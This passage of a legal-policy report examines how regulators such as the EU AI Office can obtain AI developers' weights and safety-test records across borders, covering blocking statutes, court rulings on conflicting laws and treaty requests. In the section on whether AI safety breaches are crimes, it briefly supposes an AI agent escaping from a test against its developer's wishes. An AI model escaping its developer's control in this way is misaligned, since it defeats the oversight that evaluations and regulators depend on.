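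Model weights are also data, and approval to hand them over would probably be the hardest to get because they are so valuable. Article 41 might also apply, since models can memorise and repeat personal information from their training text. The EU's data protection authorities concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and a Chinese ministry could adopt the same reasoning. China also controls exports of some AI technologies. Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reports that the Ministry of Commerce is adding 40 products from AI and other sectors to a list that requires registration before export, but it is unclear whether model weights are among them.

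These rules matter little for weights that a developer has already published, as DeepSeek has, but they still apply to the developer's logs and test records.

The AI Office can partly avoid Article 36 by requesting the technical documentation from the developer's authorised representative in the EU, since that copy is already outside China. The developer would have sent it to a private firm before any investigation began, which looks more like ordinary business than an answer to a foreign authority. If the Ministry of Justice later issued an announcement naming the AI Office's investigation, the representative would face a harder choice about whether to hand the copy over. CMS reads these announcements as aimed at information leaving China, which would leave documents already in Europe outside the ban. But if the absence of a territorial limit means the ban also applies abroad, as Squire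 Patton Boggs suggests, the representative could be put on the malicious entity list for complying with the AI Office's request.

Testing the model over an API would not solve the problem either. The weights would stay in China, but an engineer in Hangzhou would have to open an account for the Commission's testers and perhaps switch off the safeguards. Both acts would count as assistance once the ministry had named the investigation.

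### What could stop an American developer

The United States has no general blocking statute, but several of its laws could block the disclosure of particular records to a foreign authority. Export controls come closest to covering weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring an export licence for the unpublished weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule made exceptions for companies based in closely allied countries, but it did not clearly provide for a developer handing its weights to a foreign regulator.

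Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the department announced that it would rescind the whole framework and not enforce it in the meantime. The control on weights therefore never took practical effect, and a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI would need a licence only if some other export rule applied. That could change quickly, and a new rule of this kind could make it illegal to send a copy of the weights to Brussels. A supervised test on the developer's own machines might still be possible, because the weights would not leave the country.

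Some evaluation records may be harder to export than the weights. American law restricts the export of detailed technical information about producing certain pathogens and weapons, unless the information is already public. If a model gave a working method during a biological weapons evaluation, exporting the transcript could require a licence.

Classification also limits what a developer can disclose about tests of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge. The US Energy Department has run such tests on Anthropic's models. Under American law, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret as soon as it is created, even if the person who created it works outside government. A developer that gave a foreign regulator the full answers from such a test could commit a serious crime. It could still disclose that the test took place and perhaps provide an unclassified summary, but the regulator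 would have to rely on the US government's account of the rest.

The Stored Communications Act, a US law of 1986, could also prevent an American developer from simply handing over users' conversations to show how people had misused its model. The Act generally bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from giving the contents to a foreign government, but courts have not settled how it applies to chatbots. Even if it does apply, it would not justify withholding training logs.

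American politicians have also proposed blocking statutes. Senator Bill Hagerty's PROTECT USA Act, introduced in March 2025, would forbid certain American companies from complying with foreign sustainability rules, mainly the EU's. It had not passed by the end of 2025. In Wyoming, the proposed GRANITE Act would let people sue foreign governments that try to enforce censorship orders against them. Neither proposal is about AI evidence, but Hagerty's bill could serve as a model for one that is. A law that specifically banned compliance with the EU's AI Act would put American developers in much the same position as Nuctech.

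### For and against blocking

Supporters of blocking statutes argue that information orders get around the limits on enforcement jurisdiction, because a state can obtain files from abroad by threatening the company that owns them, while the government of the country where the files are held has no say. In the uranium case, American lawyers asked British courts to help punish conduct that friendly governments had encouraged. Geopolitechs describes a similar view among commentators in China, who argue that a foreign authority should use official channels between states instead of pressuring companies.

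The trade-secret argument for blocking disclosure is stronger for AI than it was for uranium. Minutes of a cartel meeting have little commercial value once the cartel is over, whereas a rival could run stolen model weights the same day. A home government may reasonably want to know how a foreign regulator will protect such files, and a company facing a large fine may be unable to insist on an answer. The EU can hardly object to blocking in principle, because it has forbidden European companies to comply with certain American sanctions since 1996, and its data protection law restricts transfers of personal data in response to foreign orders.

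But a blocking statute protects the guilty as well as the innocent, and the company often has more influence over its use than the government does. A developer can apply for permission to send its test results if they are good, or cite the ban without applying if they are alarming. Under Decree 835, a company may even suggest that the ministry examine a foreign measure, so it could prompt the order that it later uses as an excuse. The people at risk may also live in another country. If a model made in Hangzhou can help someone attack a hospital in Lyon, a Chinese ministry has little reason to consider French patients' interest in the test records.

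How reasonable a ban is depends largely on whether the government offers another way to get the evidence. China's advice to use official channels is fair in a criminal case covered by a treaty but of little use to the AI Office, whose cases are administrative. It also matters whether the government has a deadline to respond. SISSE must give its opinion within a month, but Article 36 of China's Data Security Law sets no time limit, so a developer could still be waiting for approval when the model under investigation becomes obsolete.

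## How courts decide when one law demands what another forbids

A foreign court may order a developer to hand over its test reports while the developer is still waiting for its own government's approval to release them. The developer must then either break the law at home or defy the court. American judges have faced this conflict since at least the 1950s, mostly in disputes over banks, aircraft and seized property rather than cartels. They decide first whether to order the documents and then, separately, what penalty the company deserves if it does not produce them.

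### The Swiss bank records

During the Second World War, the US government seized the American assets of a Swiss holding company as enemy property. The company sued to get them back. The government argued that the company had conspired with a Swiss bank, Sturzenegger, to hide assets of the German chemical group I. G. Farben, and the trial court ordered it to produce the bank's records. Two weeks before the deadline in June 1950, the Swiss Federal Attorney seized the files on the ground that disclosure would break Swiss laws on economic espionage and banking secrecy, according to the trial court's opinion on vLex (1953).

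A special master appointed by the court to investigate found that the company had tried diligently to comply and that Swiss law prevented full disclosure. Quimbee's *Société Internationale Pour Participations Industrielles et Commerciales, S.A. v. Rogers* recounts that the company also sought waivers. The company eventually produced about 190,000 documents, but some were still missing, and the trial court dismissed its suit.

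In *Societe Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the production order but reversed the dismissal of the company's case. The justices reasoned that if Swiss law could prevent an American court from ordering production, people would have a reason to place American assets with firms in countries that guarantee secrecy. But they found dismissal too harsh a penalty because the company had been unable to comply.

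The government suspected that the company had "deliberately courted" the Swiss ban. The justices said proof of this would have been vital in deciding whether the dismissal was justified. A Chinese developer that used Decree 835 to prompt a ban on handing over its own evidence would therefore find it hard to claim good faith.

### The Hague Evidence Convention

In August 1980 a Rallye light aircraft crashed in Iowa. Three people sued its makers, two companies owned by the French state, and asked for documents held in France. The companies replied that French law forbade them to answer and that the plaintiffs had to make their request through the Hague Evidence Convention.

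Under the 1970 Hague Evidence Convention, a court in one member state sends a letter of request to an authority in another, which collects the evidence under its own law. The treaty covers only civil and commercial matters, and only judicial authorities can send requests. The AI Office therefore could not use it, though an American regulator that sued a developer in court might be able to. Members can also refuse pretrial requests for documents, and 13 of the 17 members had restricted such requests by 1986. China, which joined later, accepts them only for documents that are clearly listed in the request and closely connected with the case.

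In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. United States District Court* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that American courts may use the Hague Evidence Convention but do not have to. All nine justices agreed that it was not the only lawful route. The majority thought it implausible that the United States had given up its own procedures in a treaty that let other members refuse its requests. It also noted that the French companies had chosen to sell aircraft in America, where their competitors had to produce documents under the ordinary rules.

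The justices split five to four on whether courts should normally try the convention first. The majority said no, because letters of request are often slow, expensive and less likely to produce the evidence. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the other four, wanted courts to presume in favour of the convention unless using it would be futile or had already proved unhelpful. He warned that judges would weigh foreign interests badly, and thought the government was better equipped to do so.

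### The five factors

The majority told judges to decide each case on its facts rather than by a general rule, with comity in mind, meaning respect for the laws and interests of other countries. It took five factors from a draft by the American Law Institute but did not say how much weight each should get.

A judge considers how important the documents are to the case. The minutes of a meeting where competitors set prices may be the only direct proof of a cartel, while travel receipts might just confirm what other evidence shows. In an AI case, the model's full answers in a weapons test would usually matter more than slides summarising them.

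A judge is also more likely to enforce a specific request. In the aircraft case, the justices contrasted a narrow question about who flew the Rallye's test flights with a broad demand for all the design specifications, drawings and engineering changes for part of its wing. A regulator that asks for the log of one training run is therefore in a stronger position than one that asks for everything about the model.

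The third factor is whether the information originated in the United States. This often favours a foreign developer, because its engineers created the records abroad. But if an American contractor ran a safety test and sent the results to a developer in Hangzhou, the developer would struggle to argue that the results originated entirely in China.

Then the judge considers whether the evidence is available some other way, such as through a treaty, a copy in another country or a version without the protected details. The alternative has to work in practice, so a judge is unlikely to withhold an order because of a treaty that a government routinely ignores.

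The last factor, usually the hardest to assess, is national interest. The judge compares how much refusal would harm important U.S. interests with how much disclosure would harm those of the country where the information is. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, a blocking statute matters here only so far as its terms and enforcement show a government's interest in keeping specific kinds of material secret. The French law was broad and rarely enforced, so it showed little such interest.

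Blackmun's worry about this comparison is reasonable, since an American judge knows American interests better than foreign ones and works for one of the two governments. But a presumption in favour of treaties would let a government protect a company by answering requests slowly.

### Fines on three Chinese banks

The best-known recent test of the method is a sanctions case rather than an antitrust case. American investigators believed a Chinese front company had moved dollars for a North Korean state-owned business, helping to pay for North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. In December 2017 they subpoenaed records from three Chinese banks that had handled the payments. They did not suspect the banks of wrongdoing.

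Chinese law required the American investigators to request evidence through the two countries' agreement on legal assistance in criminal matters. The investigators refused because past requests had usually failed. American officials travelled to China twice to negotiate, and China's Ministry of Justice promised to process a request promptly. Chief Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington did not believe a request would succeed, and in March 2019 she ordered the banks to comply. The appeal opinion, *In re Sealed Case* (2019), reproduced by the Caselaw Access Project, recounts that she found the American interest in national security stronger than China's interest in enforcing its disclosure laws.

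The banks still refused. In April Howell held them in contempt and fined each $50,000 a day, starting only if they lost their appeal. One bank argued that it had largely complied by finding and preserving the records and asking Chinese officials for permission to release them. Howell answered that preserving documents was expected and did not count as producing them (*In re Grand Jury Investigation of Possible Violations*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia). A developer that put its training logs under a legal hold but sent nothing would probably get the same answer.

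The appeals court upheld the fines that summer. It accepted that the banks would have to break Chinese law to comply, according to JD Supra, but held that American national security justified the order. But in 1987 the same court had refused to let a judge hold a foreign bank in contempt for withholding records protected by another country's law. That case also involved a criminal investigation, so the seriousness of the crime alone does not decide these cases.

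The fines are harder to reconcile with the Swiss case. Howell agreed that the banks were sincere about answering a treaty request, but thought they had exaggerated the danger of punishment in China. In her view, they stopped acting in good faith when they defied a clear order merely because they disagreed with it. The penalties also had different purposes. Dismissal would have ended the Swiss company's claim even though the company could do no more to comply, whereas a daily fine is meant to make a company comply and stops when it does.

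The banks' case is a qualified success for investigators. The fine of $50,000 a day comes to about $18 million a year, and Howell said she might raise it if the multi-billion-dollar banks did not comply. The Justice Department also had a much stronger threat against the bank with no American branch, because the Patriot Act let it seek to cut off the accounts that bank used at American banks to handle dollars. By August 2019 it had not done so against any of the three, according to Freshfields' *Banks face difficult decisions on compliance with US subpoenas* (2019). It is unclear whether the banks ever produced the records.

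There also appears to be no current systematic count of how often American courts order production despite a blocking statute. The well-known cases are a poor sample because companies that comply quietly or settle leave no judgment, and grand jury disputes often stay secret.

### How far to trust a government's account of its law

In all these cases, the judge must find out what the foreign law forbids. The foreign government can explain its law to the court, but it may also want to protect the company.

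In the leading case, American buyers of vitamin C accused Chinese manufacturers of fixing export prices. The manufacturers said Chinese law had required them to coordinate, and China's Ministry of Commerce confirmed this to the court. A jury awarded the buyers damages, which came to about $147 million after tripling. A federal appeals court then threw the case out because it considered itself bound by the ministry's reasonable reading of Chinese law.

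In June 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. According to SCOTUSblog's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*, American courts should give a foreign government's statement "respectful consideration" but need not treat it as conclusive. Judges should consider how clear and thorough the statement is, what supports it, why the government made it, and whether it matches the government's earlier statements. The last factor was a problem for China, which had told the World Trade Organization that it had stopped controlling vitamin C exports.

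Fahrenthold (2019), in *Respectful Consideration*, criticised the justices for not giving the new standard a definite weight. The appeals court's 2021 decision supports this criticism, because the court looked at the Chinese rules again, this time without treating the ministry's word as binding, and still ruled for the manufacturers.

That dispute was about whether Chinese law required the price-fixing, but judges have applied the same rule when a company says foreign law forbids it to disclose evidence. In January 2019 the D.C. Circuit upheld a fine of $50,000 a day on a company owned by an unnamed foreign state, "Country A". The company had said that Country A's law forbade it to answer a subpoena. The court required the company to prove this, and neither its lawyers nor a regulator from Country A persuaded the judges. A ministry that wants to protect a developer's test results would therefore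 do better to send a detailed letter citing a classification decision made before the dispute than to object in general terms.

### The European approach

Marc van der Woude's 2024 order in the Nuctech case leaves less room for foreign interests. Besides EU law, he accepted only international law as a possible limit on the Commission's demands. Because Nuctech and its parent had chosen to do business in Europe, they could not in principle use another country's rules to resist European ones. He said a court might "exceptionally" have to weigh the risks under foreign law.

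A company can still argue that obeying would force it to commit a crime, but the General Court of the European Union expected Nuctech to provide evidence that the Chinese laws it cited applied to the emails in question, and that the Chinese authorities had refused its request for permission. Nuctech cited prison sentences of up to seven years under the state secrets law, but did not show that any of the mailboxes contained a state secret. Van der Woude also noted that Nuctech had not suggested another way to supply the information without breaking Chinese law.

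Chinese fines did not help Nuctech's case either, because a company can usually recover lost money later. According to Simmons & Simmons, the Court of Justice rejected Nuctech's appeal in 2025 and found the warnings about suspended business and lost licences unsupported or too uncertain.

Nuctech told the EU court at a hearing in April 2026 that EU officials had made it hand over digital information "under duress", although this risked breaking China's data security law (Crofts, 2026, *EU court questions Nuctech's 'accessibility' of Chinese information in FSR raid*). So the Commission got some data, though perhaps not the disputed mailboxes.

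American and European courts both require the company to prove that foreign law forbids disclosure. The main difference is that an American judge considers the other state's interests before ordering production, while van der Woude's starting point was that a company doing business in the EU must obey EU law. The European approach makes the result easier to predict, but gives foreign governments less reason to feel that their interests were considered. The final Nuctech judgment could still change the European approach.

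### Does a formal prohibition order change the answer?

China's orders on Nuctech and JD.com made the conflict more direct because they named particular investigations. An American court could still demand documents despite such an order. The Swiss Federal Attorney also acted against one particular disclosure in 1950, and the production order still stood.

The order could still help the company at both stages. It shows that the government cares about this investigation, which a rarely enforced statute would not show. It also makes punishment at home more likely, which can count in the company's favour. According to the American Law Institute's *DC Circuit Court Cites Foreign Relations 4th*, the appeals court in the Chinese banks' case cited the institute's current guidance, which allows a court to excuse a company that faces severe penalties under another country's law and has tried in good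 faith to avoid the conflict.

But American judges may give less weight to a foreign government's secrecy order if it was issued only after they asked for evidence. In 1992 a federal appeals court in California upheld a fine of $10,000 a day on Beijing Ever Bright, a Chinese state-owned company that would not disclose its assets to a creditor. China's State Secrecy Bureau had told the company to withhold the information. The judges noted that the company used to give such details to business partners and that the government had shown no interest in keeping them secret before the lawsuit.

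The recent Chinese orders are also weak because they do not identify the information they protect, while American courts look for an interest in specific material. The government's public explanation is a little more precise. In Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026), a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson complained that the EU had asked Chinese banks for details unrelated to the JD.com case. A judge could remove those items instead of rejecting the whole request.

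In the EU, a prohibition order under Decree 835 would provide some of the proof that Nuctech lacked in 2024. The company would still have to show that it had applied for the decree's exemption. Even a refusal to grant the exemption would not make the Commission's request unlawful under EU law, though it might be a reason for a lower fine. No court appears to have ruled yet on the effect of such an order.

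### A worked example

Suppose a developer in Country Alpha sells chatbot subscriptions in the United States and the EU. In March it tests whether its new model can help someone make a dangerous virus. In April it releases the model with a short statement that the test raised no serious concerns. The full results are on a server in Alpha, where the law forbids sending them abroad without a ministry's approval. Suppose also that Congress has created an AI regulator that can demand safety records. The regulator asks a court to order the developer to produce the questions, answers, scores and dates from this one test.

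The first two factors favour the regulator, because the answers may be the only proof that the April statement was misleading and the request covers a single test. The third favours the developer, because its staff ran the test in Alpha.

The regulator could run its own tests on the model, but these would show what the model can do now, not what the developer knew in April. Alpha's officials could also let American experts read the results in Alpha. If nobody has tried this, the judge might tell the regulator to ask first.

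The comparison of interests depends on why Alpha forbids the export. If it wants to protect a successful company from embarrassment, its interest is weak. But the answers could include usable instructions for making the virus, and every government has an interest in keeping those from spreading. The judge could order the scores and dates immediately and let a few cleared experts read the answers at a secure site. With that protection, the judge would probably order production. A developer that then applied to the ministry, sent everything the ministry allowed and documented what it refused would have a good argument against a heavy penalty, though the banks' case shows that the developer could still lose.

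The AI Office would send its own request under Article 91 of the AI Act. If the developer challenged it, an EU court following van der Woude's reasoning would ask whether the results were necessary for checking compliance with the Act, which they probably are. The court would give much less weight to Alpha's reasons for the ban. The developer would have to show that the ban covers these particular results, that the ministry refused permission, and that it could not supply the information in another form. This prediction is uncertain because it applies an interim ruling on foreign subsidies to a different law.

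Small changes to the facts could lead to a different result:

| Change | American court | EU court |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator asks for all safety records | The judge may narrow the request or refuse it | The AI Office may be unable to show that it needs them all |
| The developer never asked for permission | The developer loses its best argument against a fine | The excuse probably fails |
| The ministry refuses in writing and explains the danger of these answers | Alpha's interest counts for more, and a fine is less likely | The developer has evidence that Nuctech lacked, but the request can still be valid |
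| An office outside Alpha already has a copy | The judge can order that copy, and Alpha's ban may not apply | The developer can answer without exporting anything from Alpha |
| The developer only publishes its weights and has no American customers | The court may have no power over the developer, so the factors never come up | The Act can still apply if the model is on the EU market |

A developer's claim of good faith depends largely on what it asked its own ministry and when. A regulator should therefore request the developer's application and the ministry's reply along with the test results. The claim is much weaker if the developer applied for permission to disclose only after a court threatened to fine it, or told the ministry that the request for evidence was broader than it was.

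## Asking the other government for help

A regulator can avoid a conflict between two countries' laws if the developer's own government collects the evidence and passes it on, because the developer then has to obey only its own authorities. Even strict blocking statutes, such as the French and Chinese ones, usually allow this. But the regulator needs an agreement that covers its case and a foreign government willing to help.

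### How a treaty request works

Suppose a French prosecutor is investigating a death and suspects that an American company released an AI model despite alarming test results. The results are in San Francisco. France and the United States have a mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT), so the prosecutor can ask the US government to get the results.

The prosecutor drafts a request that describes the facts, the suspected crime, the records sought and their relevance to the case. The request must go through each country's central authority, usually in its justice ministry, and cannot go directly to the company or to a Californian court. The French justice ministry checks the request and forwards it with a translation to the Office of International Affairs in the US Justice Department.

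Lawyers in Washington then decide whether the treaty covers the request. Many treaties have a dual criminality test, which requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, though the offences can have different names. Some treaties apply this test to every request and others only to searches and seizures. At a minimum, according to OECD/ICN (2021), the conduct must be a crime in the country making the request. US law also allows a judge to issue a search warrant for a foreign authority only if the conduct would be punishable by more than a year in prison in the United States.

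The US government can refuse on other grounds. Treaties commonly allow refusal if the offence is political, or if helping would harm the requested country's sovereignty, security or other essential interests. Each government largely decides for itself what the vague phrase "essential interests" covers.

If the US government accepts the request, a federal prosecutor asks a judge to order the company to hand over the records, and the company can contest the order. The two countries' central authorities pass the records to the French prosecutor, who can normally use them only for the purpose stated in the request.

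In cartel cases, evidence requested from another government can often take more than a year to arrive, according to the OECD/ICN. President Obama's Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies estimated in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to fulfill foreign requests for electronic records.

The AI Office cannot normally use this procedure because its cases are administrative. A prosecutor in Paris or Berlin could make a request in a related criminal case, but the limits on how the evidence may be used might then prevent the prosecutor from giving it to the AI Office.

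Even prosecutors could not always use these treaties against cartels. The treaty that the United States and Britain signed in 1994 excluded antitrust cases. Britain had passed the Protection of Trading Interests Act only 14 years earlier and did not yet treat price-fixing as a crime in itself. The two governments removed the exclusion in 2001, and Parliament made the most serious cartels a crime the following year.

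A treaty that covers cartels can work well. In the early 1990s, American and Canadian investigators used the treaty between their countries to investigate makers of thermal fax paper, and companies pleaded guilty in both countries.

### The American law of 1994

The U.S. Congress' *International Antitrust Enforcement Assistance Act* (1994) lets a foreign competition authority ask the Attorney General for evidence, including in administrative cases, if its government has signed an agreement with the United States. The Attorney General may deny all or part of the request. Otherwise, the Justice Department and the FTC can investigate a suspected breach of the foreign country's antitrust law with the same powers they use for breaches of American law.

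Robert Pitofsky, then chairman of the FTC, said in an agency statement that the inability to share confidential information had "severely limited" international cooperation before the Act.

The first agreement under the Act was with Australia, in April 1999. The agreement, published in the Federal Register as *Notice of Agreement entered into by the Government of the United States* (1999), lets each country's competition authorities ask the other's to take testimony, obtain documents and carry out searches. A request must explain the suspected breach, the evidence and its relevance. A search request must also describe the place precisely and justify the search under the law of the country that will carry it out.

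The agreement drops the dual criminality requirement, so either country may help even if the conduct would be legal under its own antitrust law. Australia's treasurer, Peter Costello, highlighted this feature in *Competition Enforcement Assistance Agreement with United States*. The same provision would be especially useful for AI, since few countries have similar safety rules.

But either country can refuse a request that would take too many resources, break its own law or be "contrary to the public interest". Before refusing, it must discuss whether it could help in part or under certain conditions, and it must explain any refusal. The country that receives the evidence must keep it confidential and may use it only in the case and for the purpose named in its request, unless the authority that supplied the evidence agrees otherwise in writing.

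The agreement with Australia was still the only one under the Act when OECD/ICN reviewed the field in 2021. One reason may be a provision on using evidence for purposes other than antitrust. In 2007 the Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress had set up, recommended clarifying that agreements did not have to include the provision, because it appeared to deter other governments. The Australian agreement allows such use if it is essential to a significant law enforcement objective and the authority that supplied the evidence consents. A foreign government may not want evidence it gave for a competition case to be used in, say, a tax prosecution. Developers and their governments would probably have the same worry about test results that reveal how a model could help with a weapon.

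### Sharing evidence that an authority already has

Most agreements between competition authorities, which lawyers call first-generation agreements, are much weaker. They cover telling each other about cases, coordinating their timing and considering each other's interests, but not exchanging companies' confidential information. In *Trading Secrets*, Friedbacher (1996) considered this their essential limitation. They have nevertheless multiplied, and by April 2017 there were at least 180 memoranda between competition authorities.

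Second-generation agreements allow authorities to exchange confidential evidence without the company's consent. Until 2013, the only such agreement devoted to competition was between Australia and the United States. A few others followed, including agreements between the EU and Switzerland (2013), the authorities of Canada and New Zealand (2016), and the Nordic countries (2017).

Under the EU–Swiss agreement, an authority can pass on evidence it already has if both sides are investigating the same or related conduct. It may not pass on a cartel member's application for leniency unless the applicant agrees. The agreement doesn't allow Swiss officials to search a company in Zurich for the Commission, so the Commission can use the agreement to get documents only if Swiss officials have already collected them for their own case.

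Authorities inside the EU can do more for each other through the European Competition Network. OECD/ICN describe an Italian investigation, opened in November 2014, into the prices that the South African group Aspen charged for cancer drugs. At Italy's request, Irish officials inspected the premises of two Aspen companies with registered offices in Dublin. They sent the documents to the Italian authority, which added them to its file and fined Aspen €5.2 million in 2016.

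The UK left this network with Brexit. Cooperation on cases has since been largely informal, according to DLA Piper (2026). Freshfields' *EU UK competition cooperation agreement* says that authorities routinely ask companies in parallel EU and UK cases to consent to the exchange of information.

In February 2026 the two sides signed an agreement to formalise this cooperation, though neither had ratified it by April. The *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026) lets authorities share information where their own law permits it, but does not require them to. It covers the European Commission only when the Commission applies competition law, so it excludes the AI Office, even though that office is part of the Commission. Britain's competition authority could consent to some other use of evidence it had shared,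 but only if it had obtained that evidence for a competition case.

Without such an agreement, an authority can ask the company for a waiver, which is permission to share its confidential information with another authority. Companies planning a merger often agree because they want quick and consistent decisions. US agencies have had a standard waiver form for mergers and civil cases since 2013 (King & Wood Mallesons, *Sharing is caring*, 2013). In cartel cases, a company applying for leniency may sign a "procedural" waiver, which covers matters such as its identity and where the main evidence probably is, or a "full" waiver, which also covers the substance of its application.

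A developer might sign a waiver too, for example to avoid preparing separate answers for the AI Office and South Korea's science ministry. But a developer with an alarming test result to hide has little reason to sign. A waiver also can't override a ban by the developer's home government.

### What authorities say stops them

The OECD and the ICN surveyed competition authorities in 2019 and received 62 responses. The respondents' countries accounted for about 80 per cent of the world economy, but more than half of the ICN's members did not reply. The survey may overstate how much authorities cooperate, because those with little experience of cooperation may have been less likely to answer.

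Cooperation outside regional networks had become more common. The share of authorities with no experience of it in a case fell from 31 per cent in 2007–2012 to 9 per cent in 2012–2018. But much of this cooperation was limited to discussion. In cartel cases, authorities most often told each other how far their investigations had progressed. Ninety per cent never shared a company's business information without a waiver, and only seven in the whole survey said they could share confidential information outside regional networks without one.

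Forty per cent of the authorities surveyed had asked another authority to gather evidence or been asked to do so, up from 31 per cent in the 2012 survey. Most of them had made or received fewer than five requests. Only eight authorities had worked together more closely outside their regional networks, for example through joint inspections or interviews.

Respondents also rated the importance of the obstacles they faced. About half of all respondents answered each question:

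| Obstacle | High importance | Low importance |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limits | 61% | 0% |
| No waiver from the company | 45% | 27% |
| Low willingness to cooperate | 39% | 42% |
| Lack of resources or time | 38% | 42% |
| Lack of trust | 30% | 42% |
| Dual criminality, in cartel cases | 21% | 58% |

Dual criminality probably ranks low because most competition authorities run administrative cases and seldom use criminal treaties. Their main problem is that national law does not let them share the information they hold. AI regulators will probably face this problem too, and they start without the personal contacts that competition officials have built over decades. Several authorities in the survey said that formal cooperation depends on trust, which usually develops through informal contact first.

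### What exists for AI

The main forum for governments' technical AI experts is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten original members included the United States, the UK, Japan, South Korea and the EU, but not China. Members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, such as tests of how models behave in different languages.

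National AI safety institutes also have agreements with each other. The British and American institutes signed one in April 2024 and later jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. These agreements cover research and testing. The institutes generally cannot compel a developer to produce records, so they depend on developers to give them access voluntarily.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. It is unclear whether the EU has made any such arrangement for AI enforcement. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI provides for its members to exchange information about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not set up a procedure for collecting a developer's test records.

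Governments could extend the institutes' agreements to cover enforcement, since the institutes may already have the results a regulator wants. For example, the British institute might have found that a model could help with a cyberattack, and its report would show the AI Office what the developer learned before release. But if developers expected such reports to lead to fines, they might stop giving the institutes early access. Competition authorities similarly worry that cartel members may not confess if they expect their confessions to reach other authorities or people suing for damages. It would probably be safer to let regulators share evidence they obtained by compulsion, but keep voluntary test results out of enforcement cases unless the developer consents.

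### The French request about X and Grok

Even with a treaty, a government can refuse to help for political reasons. The United States appears to have done so in a French criminal investigation of Elon Musk's social media platform X and Grok, the chatbot built by his company xAI.

The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened the investigation in January 2025, after a French lawmaker alleged that X's algorithms were biased. *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X’s alleged “complicity”* (Petrequin, 2026) reports that the investigation later expanded to sexually explicit deepfakes and to posts in which Grok allegedly denied the Holocaust, which is a crime in France. The suspected offences include complicity in possessing and spreading pornographic images of minors. Investigators searched X's French offices in February 2026 and summoned Musk and X's former chief executive,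 Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April.

France also asked the United States for help. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs had refused in a letter, which Reuters said was dated 17 April. Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* (2026) says that the office rejected several requests, including efforts to compel interviews with Musk and X executives. In the letter, the office accused France of using criminal law to regulate "a public square" for free expression, contrary to the First Amendment of the US Constitution. It also called the case "politically charged" and an attempt to regulate a social media company's business through prosecution.

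Neither government publicly confirmed the refusal in the reports from that week. The Journal's account is based on the letter, which its reporters saw. *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (Sultan and Hummel, 2026) reports that the prosecutors said they had no knowledge of the letter and that the Justice Department did not respond to questions. Both accounts can be true, because the letter went to France's justice ministry and may not yet have reached the prosecutors.

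Uren (2026) reports in *Musk Snubs French Authorities* that neither Musk nor Yaccarino came to the interviews. The prosecutors had said the pair's absence would not stop the investigation.

Dual criminality doesn't seem to explain the refusal. American law protects Holocaust denial as speech, so it would be unsurprising if the Justice Department refused to help with that part of the case. But spreading sexual images of children is a serious crime in both countries. The department could have helped with that part alone, although French prosecutors would still have had to show how a platform's managers could be complicit. In the passages quoted in the press, the department instead objects to the investigation as a whole.

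The United States has also opposed the EU's administrative enforcement against X. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company €120 million, partly because its blue checkmarks could mislead users. In September 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice announced that the US government had applied to the General Court to support X and Musk's challenge to the decision (*United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The Commission said it was ready to defend the fine (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The AI Office would be unlikely to get voluntary American help with a similar case against xAI.

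Requests can also go unanswered when no technology company is involved. Authorities in Poland, Norway, Latvia, the UK and Germany said in September that the Justice Department had not responded to formal requests about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to Raw Story's *Trump's DOJ ghosts five European nations hunting Jeffrey Epstein's global network* (2026), which relied on another newspaper's reporting. That case is politically sensitive in the United States, so it is weak evidence of how the department treats routine requests.

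The X case was a hard test of American willingness to help, because it involved speech and a company whose owner had close ties to the US government. A request for the results of an AI model's biological weapons evaluation would raise fewer free speech concerns, and the US government might want to see those results itself. But the case shows that a treaty gives a foreign prosecutor little assurance of help if the other government considers the investigation an attack on one of its companies.

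### Would an AI safety breach count as a crime?

Most breaches of today's AI safety laws would fail the dual criminality test because they are not crimes in either jurisdiction. Under the EU AI Act, model providers face administrative fines. California's SB 53 and New York's law provide for civil penalties, which in California can reach $1 million per violation. If an American developer did not give the AI Office its evaluation results, a request to Washington would fail at the first step, because withholding them is not a crime in the EU.

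Prosecutors could sometimes rely on an older offence. A developer that lied to investors about a dangerous test result might have committed fraud, which is a crime almost everywhere. The hacking incidents of summer 2026 might also qualify, because breaking into a computer system is a crime in many countries. But prosecutors usually have to prove that a person intended the break-in, which would be difficult if an AI agent escaped from a test against its developer's wishes.

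A state could make treaties useful for AI safety by creating a specific offence, such as knowingly falsifying or concealing the results of a dangerous-capability test. The maximum sentence would have to exceed a year in prison to satisfy the American rule on search warrants and similar thresholds elsewhere. The developer's home country would need a law against the same conduct. The treaty or the country supplying the evidence would have to let prosecutors share it with the AI regulator. Otherwise, the evidence might be usable only in the criminal case.

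The state should keep this offence separate from the regulator's information orders and punish failure to answer an order with civil fines. If refusing an order were a crime, courts might be reluctant to apply the power abroad, as in the KBR case.

Governments could also avoid criminal law by writing an AI version of the Australian–American agreement. Securities regulators already have a similar arrangement on a larger scale. Since 2002, more than 120 have joined a memorandum under which they obtain and exchange confidential evidence for each other's investigations. To join, a regulator must show that its national law gives it the necessary powers. The same condition would exclude many governments from an AI equivalent today, because their agencies lack the power to demand test results for their own investigations and so could not demand them for the AI Office.

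## Evidence that companies and insiders bring themselves

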